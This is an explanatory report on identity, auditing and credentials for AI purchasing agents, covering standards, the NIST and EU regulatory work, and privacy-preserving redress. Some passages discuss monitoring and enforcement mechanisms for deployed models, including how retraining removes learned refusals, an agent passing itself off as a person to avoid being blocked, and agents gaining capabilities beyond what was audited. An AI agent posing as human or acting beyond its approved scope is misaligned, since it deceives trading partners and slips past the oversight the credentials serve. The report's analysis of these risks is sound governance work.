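A claim is most credible when its issuer would suffer if it were false. If the hospital signs a permission for its agent to spend €50,000, it may have to pay for whatever the agent orders, so it has little reason to overstate the amount. But the hospital loses nothing by signing a claim that its agent always follows the rules, and that claim helps it get credit.

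The operator's signature also doesn't show which person approved an order. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov told a conference that a password or passkey can't show whether a person or the agent used it. iProov proposes checking for a live face when an order is approved. The company sells these checks, but the problem is real for a hospital whose agent has access to its manager's login.

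Cloud providers could fill a gap in hardware attestation, which doesn't show where a machine is or who can open it. Ansari discusses proposals for the providers to verify their customers' identities and keep records for regulators. These checks and records are easier to manage for a few large training runs than for everyday use of a model, which produces huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs.

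Auditors have the most awkward incentives. Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor €15,000 in staff time and a careless one costs €2,000. If discovery would cost the auditor €200,000 in lost business, a 5% chance of discovery means an expected loss of €10,000, which is less than the €13,000 saved by being careless. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is €20,000, which is more than the saving. These numbers are invented, but they show why repeating a random sample of audits would help, since it would make discovery more likely. Suppliers could also choose and pay the auditor jointly, which would remove its reason to please the hospital.

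Some organisations want certification to become compulsory. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks the US government's standards institute to demonstrate a system in which agents need a behavioural safety credential before they may act in sensitive settings. Issuers of those credentials would profit from such a rule. The proposal's link to insurance is more promising, because an insurer that pays for an agent's bad orders loses money when it accepts carelessly issued certificates.

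Even a careful audit goes out of date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a webinar with John Fiske, who chairs a group on identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, an industry body. He said that people can create agents without a standard process for issuing credentials. His group also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains new capabilities but keeps its old level of trust. For example, a hospital might add a payment tool to an agent that the auditor approved only to search catalogues. To prevent this, the auditor should tie the approval to a measurement of the whole configuration and set it to expire soon.

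### Trust lists and accreditation

The wholesaler can't investigate every auditor itself, so it might use a trust list, a signed list of issuers and the claims each may make. Its software would check the auditor's credential like this:

1. Download the list and check the signature of whoever maintains it.
2. Find the auditor's public key on the list.
3. Confirm that the list covers this type of claim. An auditor approved for financial accounts has no special standing on software.
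4. Confirm that the entry was valid when the auditor signed the credential.

Web browsers already work this way. Each comes with a list of certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' keys. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company soon went bankrupt. The removal also affected honest customers, including the Dutch government, which had to replace its certificates quickly. Auditors will similarly become harder to remove as they approve more agents.

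A long list also makes it easier to shop around for an auditor. If any of 50 auditors may approve any agent, a dishonest operator will look for the most lenient one. The wholesaler could require two approvals for large orders, or accept only some of the listed auditors.

Somebody also has to decide who belongs on the list. In accreditation, a recognised body checks that an auditor has competent staff, sound procedures and enough independence. The EU uses this method for qualified trust service providers, which provide electronic signatures and similar services with special legal status. An accredited assessor audits each provider at least every two years, a national supervisor grants the qualified status, and each member state publishes a signed list that software can read. The accreditation body doesn't repeat the auditor's work, so an accredited auditor can still do a bad audit.

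No comparable system exists for auditors of agents, but state laws might help to create one. Recent measures on AI audits include California's AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. If an agency published each auditor's name and public key, the register could serve as a trust list. But enrolment is weaker than accreditation unless the agency tests competence, and an audit of a developer's model wouldn't cover the prompt and tools that the hospital added.

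### How finished the standards are

An issuer and a verifier also need a common format. The formats in this field range from finished standards to research drafts.

| Specification | Latest stage | What the stage means |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | W3C Recommendation, May 2025 | Finished, with W3C's endorsement |
| DID 1.0 | W3C Recommendation, July 2022 | Finished, with W3C's endorsement |
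| DID 1.1 | Candidate Recommendation, March 2026 | Widely reviewed, but still needs proof that independent products can implement it |
| DID Resolution 1 | Candidate Recommendation since August 2026, revised on 28 November | The same, and the text may still change |
| SD-JWT | IETF standard, November 2025 | Finished |
| BBS | Research-group draft, January 2026 | Unfinished |

Sporny and colleagues state that publishing DID 1.1 as a Candidate Recommendation doesn't imply W3C's endorsement. To advance, it needs at least two programs that produce each testable feature and two that can read it. It also can't advance until DID Resolution has passed its own tests. The identity company Didit (2026) still listed DID 1.1 as a Candidate Recommendation on 26 November.

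DID Resolution specifies in detail how software looks up the document behind an identifier, which DID 1.0 described only in abstract terms. W3C published it as a Candidate Recommendation on 6 August, with comments due by 3 September, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1*. *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v1* (Sabadello and Zagidulin, 2026) defines a common way to request a document, but each DID method still has its own rules for fetching it. Every feature in the draft must have two independent implementations, each supporting at least two openly specified methods that another implementation also supports. A supplier's software could meet this test and still reject the method that the hospital uses.

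Software could request the DID document as it stood on an earlier date, which would help the wholesaler's auditor check old orders after the hospital replaces a key. CADE's *The World Wide Web Consortium seeks implementation feedback* mentions auditing as a use for these historical records. But support for requests by date is optional, so the wholesaler should still save a copy of the document with each order.

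The working group has marked another feature, DID URL dereferencing, as at risk, which means the group could change or remove its definition. Software uses this feature to find a particular key from an address such as `did:web:hospital.example#key-1`. Developers who build on the current text may have to revise their products.

BBS is further from standardization. It comes from a research group, and even that group's final document would not be an IETF standard. A hospital that wants stable formats today can combine Verifiable Credentials 2.0 with SD-JWT, but these standards don't define "medical supplies" or specify which auditors to trust.

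### Why a business might refuse a valid credential

A verifier can reject an agent even if all its signatures are valid. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon recently stopped Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in their web requests, and Muse doesn't send one. Amazon also objected that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta replied that it keeps them in secure storage that the model never reads.

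The article, an opinion piece, compares Amazon's text to asking people to state their names at an unguarded door. It argues that companies lack a widely adopted way to recognise each other's agents, although they have had one for people's logins for years. A signed credential would be much better evidence than the text. But Amazon would learn from it only whose agent was visiting, and might still prefer customers who browse its pages and see its advertisements.

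Better identification also lets a shop recognise and block every agent from a certain company, so an operator that expects to be blocked has a reason to let its agent pass for a person. The wholesaler, by contrast, wants the hospital's orders and saves work when software places them. Agent credentials will probably spread sooner between regular trading partners than between large competing platforms.

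### What the US government has done

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began by asking for advice on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described the project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February. The standards they listed include OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but not DIDs or verifiable credentials. They asked how an agent could prove its authority and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. But they limited the first phase to agents inside an organisation and excluded external agents from untrusted sources, the kind the wholesaler has to deal with.

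More than 600 organisations and individuals responded. SpruceID, a company that builds digital credentials, asked for signed authorisation policies that different systems can check independently. Such policies would suit the wholesaler well. According to Biometric Update, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said at the conference that more people favoured extending existing standards than replacing them.

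NIST seems to agree with the majority. Its August blog post, *Back to the Future*, argues that OAuth and SPIFFE already offer much of what agents within a company need. The post describes consumer agents as harder, because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may mistake the agent for the customer. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company that sells a rival approach, objected that an agent inherits all the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and key storage. When agents from several organisations work together, these weaknesses add up, and outsiders can't see them. The objection is fair, but new identifiers wouldn't solve the problem unless someone also inspected the administrators and the key storage.

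NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for such systems, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should take part when the stakes are high, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The principles cover consumer agents as well as those inside companies. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

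The work is still at the planning stage. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) described the demonstration project as planned. The NIST centre in charge, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis, according to its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The centre intends to publish a practice guide with working examples, but companies will not have to follow it.

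### What EU law requires

The EU has gone further, with a binding law for people and organisations, though not for agents. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by around the end of 2026. The hospital could eventually use such a wallet to prove its legal identity to the wholesaler.

The regulation encourages zero-knowledge proofs but doesn't require them. A recital says that member states should integrate privacy-preserving technologies "such as zero knowledge proof" into the wallets, but recitals explain an EU law's purpose and help courts interpret it without creating duties of their own. The binding articles require wallets to support techniques that prevent linking when a user doesn't have to be identified, but they leave the choice of technique open. A country could therefore try to comply with batches of single-use credentials instead.

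The regulation also requires very large online platforms that make users log in to let them do so with a wallet if they wish. The EU has designated Amazon's store as one of these platforms, so Amazon will have to accept a European customer's wallet. This rule does not require Amazon to deal with the customer's shopping agent.

A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would create wallets that let businesses and public bodies identify themselves and authorise others to act for them. Such a wallet would suit the hospital better than one designed mainly for citizens. But the proposal would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

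### How ready the tools are for regulators

A government that wanted to require proofs about deployed models would need to know which methods work. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring AI systems in use, verifying claims about them and enforcing rules on them. The paper, from September 2026, puts each mechanism at one of four levels:

1. Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product.
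2. Near-term: the technology exists, but needs roughly two to three years of integration or expansion.
3. Requires R&D: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms build on technology already in production, but a mechanism can reach the top level even if nobody has made it reliable enough for regulators. Ansari's estimates for the large providers match the two middle levels, near-term for attested inference and R&D for certificates that tie a reply to specific weights. FlashProve and Sable came out two months after the paper and can already tie an output to committed weights, so an estimate of five to ten years now looks too cautious on the technical side, though the large providers still have to offer such proofs to their customers.

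Ansari then considers who might cheat, combining three levels of capability, up to that of a state, with four roles: the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it. The favourable ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Retraining can also remove safeguards inside the model, such as learned refusals, but controls outside it, such as a gateway, can survive.

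The hospital is a deployer, and the wholesaler wants proof because it isn't sure the hospital will cooperate. A "currently deployable" rating alone therefore gives the wholesaler little assurance. A hospital doesn't have a state's resources, but it controls its own servers, accounts and staff.

The ratings also depend on one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one level more pessimistic on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53. A version that treats one-level differences as minor, which Ansari planned to use from the start, gave 0.74. Ansari reports both scores, but seven mechanisms are too few for either to be precise.

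Existing laws give providers little reason to adopt these tools. Ansari compares the training thresholds in the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the UK's emerging voluntary code. All three focus on the computation used to train a model, and none of the thresholds requires providers to prove anything about the model's later use.

### Hiding the operator without losing redress

Suppose an agent with an anonymous credential orders gloves for €12,000 and nobody pays. The wholesaler doesn't know whom to sue, because the zero-knowledge proof doesn't identify the agent's operator. But if every agent had to reveal its operator to everyone, competitors could follow a company's purchases, and anyone could see which patients' group had asked about a rare disease. Three kinds of arrangement try to protect both operators and those they might harm.

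With escrowed identity, a registrar checks who the hospital is, gives its agent a credential under a pseudonym and keeps the real name on file. If the hospital doesn't pay, the wholesaler shows the registrar the unpaid invoice and gets the name. This needs only ordinary digital signatures and can settle a dispute in days. But the registrar can identify every agent it has registered, and so can anyone who bribes an employee or breaks into the database.

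A pseudonym that only a court can open avoids this central file. The agent's wallet encrypts the hospital's name and sends it with the order. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name is the one in its credential, because otherwise it could encrypt nonsense. Several bodies share the decryption key, so no single one can open the name. With the small numbers from the Schnorr example, where results are modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11, it works like this:

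1. The secret opening key is 4, and the public key is 2⁴ = 16. The number 9 stands for the hospital's name.
2. The wallet picks a random number, 3. It computes 2³ = 8 and 9·16³, which leaves 18, and sends the pair (8, 18).
3. A court, a data protection authority and an ombudsman each hold one point on the line 4 + 3t, modulo 11. Their shares, for t = 1, 2 and 3, are 7, 10 and 2.
4. After a court order, the court computes 8⁷, which leaves 12, and the authority computes 8¹⁰, which leaves 3.
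5. Together they compute 12²/3 = 48, which leaves 2. Dividing 18 by 2 gives 9, the hospital's name.

Any two shares are enough, because two points determine a line. Here 2·7 − 10 = 4, which is the key. Step 5 does the same calculation in the exponents, so nobody has to assemble the key. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that point.

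This gives honest operators the most privacy but slows redress. The wholesaler needs a court order, perhaps from another country, and relies on two bodies to keep their shares safe for years. Those two bodies could also work together to reveal names in secret.

An open registry is a public list that shows who operates each agent. Anyone harmed by an agent can find the operator immediately, without asking permission, and researchers can notice if one company's agents keep causing trouble. Company registers already work like this. However, WHOIS, the public directory of internet domain owners, is a warning. For years it showed the names and addresses of many owners, including private individuals. Registrars hid most of these personal details after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and investigators now often have to request them case by case.

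| Arrangement | Who can learn the operator's name | Strongest case for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrowed identity | The registrar, and those it tells | Quick redress with simple technology | A leak or abuse at the registrar |
| Pseudonym that a court can open | Two of the three bodies, acting together | Privacy unless there is a serious dispute | Redress too slow or expensive to use |
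| Open registry | Everyone | Anyone can hold the operator to account | Surveillance by competitors and others |

All three fail if the name doesn't belong to a real business. A fraudster can register an empty company, and the wholesaler will learn its name but still not get paid. The registrar or issuer therefore has to check that the business is real, so careless issuers are a problem here too.

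A public registry seems reasonable for organisations whose agents deal with the general public, since most of them are already in public registers. It is a poor choice for private individuals, who would be better off with pseudonyms that a court can trace to them. The hospital needs neither for its glove order, because it can give its name to only the wholesaler.

Small losses need another remedy, because a €40 claim isn't worth taking to court. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on a panel at the same conference, said that in the US, credit card rules currently protect customers against fraudulent purchases by agents. A customer who paid by card can get her money back without first finding out who ran the agent. Anonymous agents could offer similar protection by leaving a deposit with a third party. A €500 deposit would cover many small claims, but the wholesaler would need one of €12,000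 before it shipped the gloves to a stranger.
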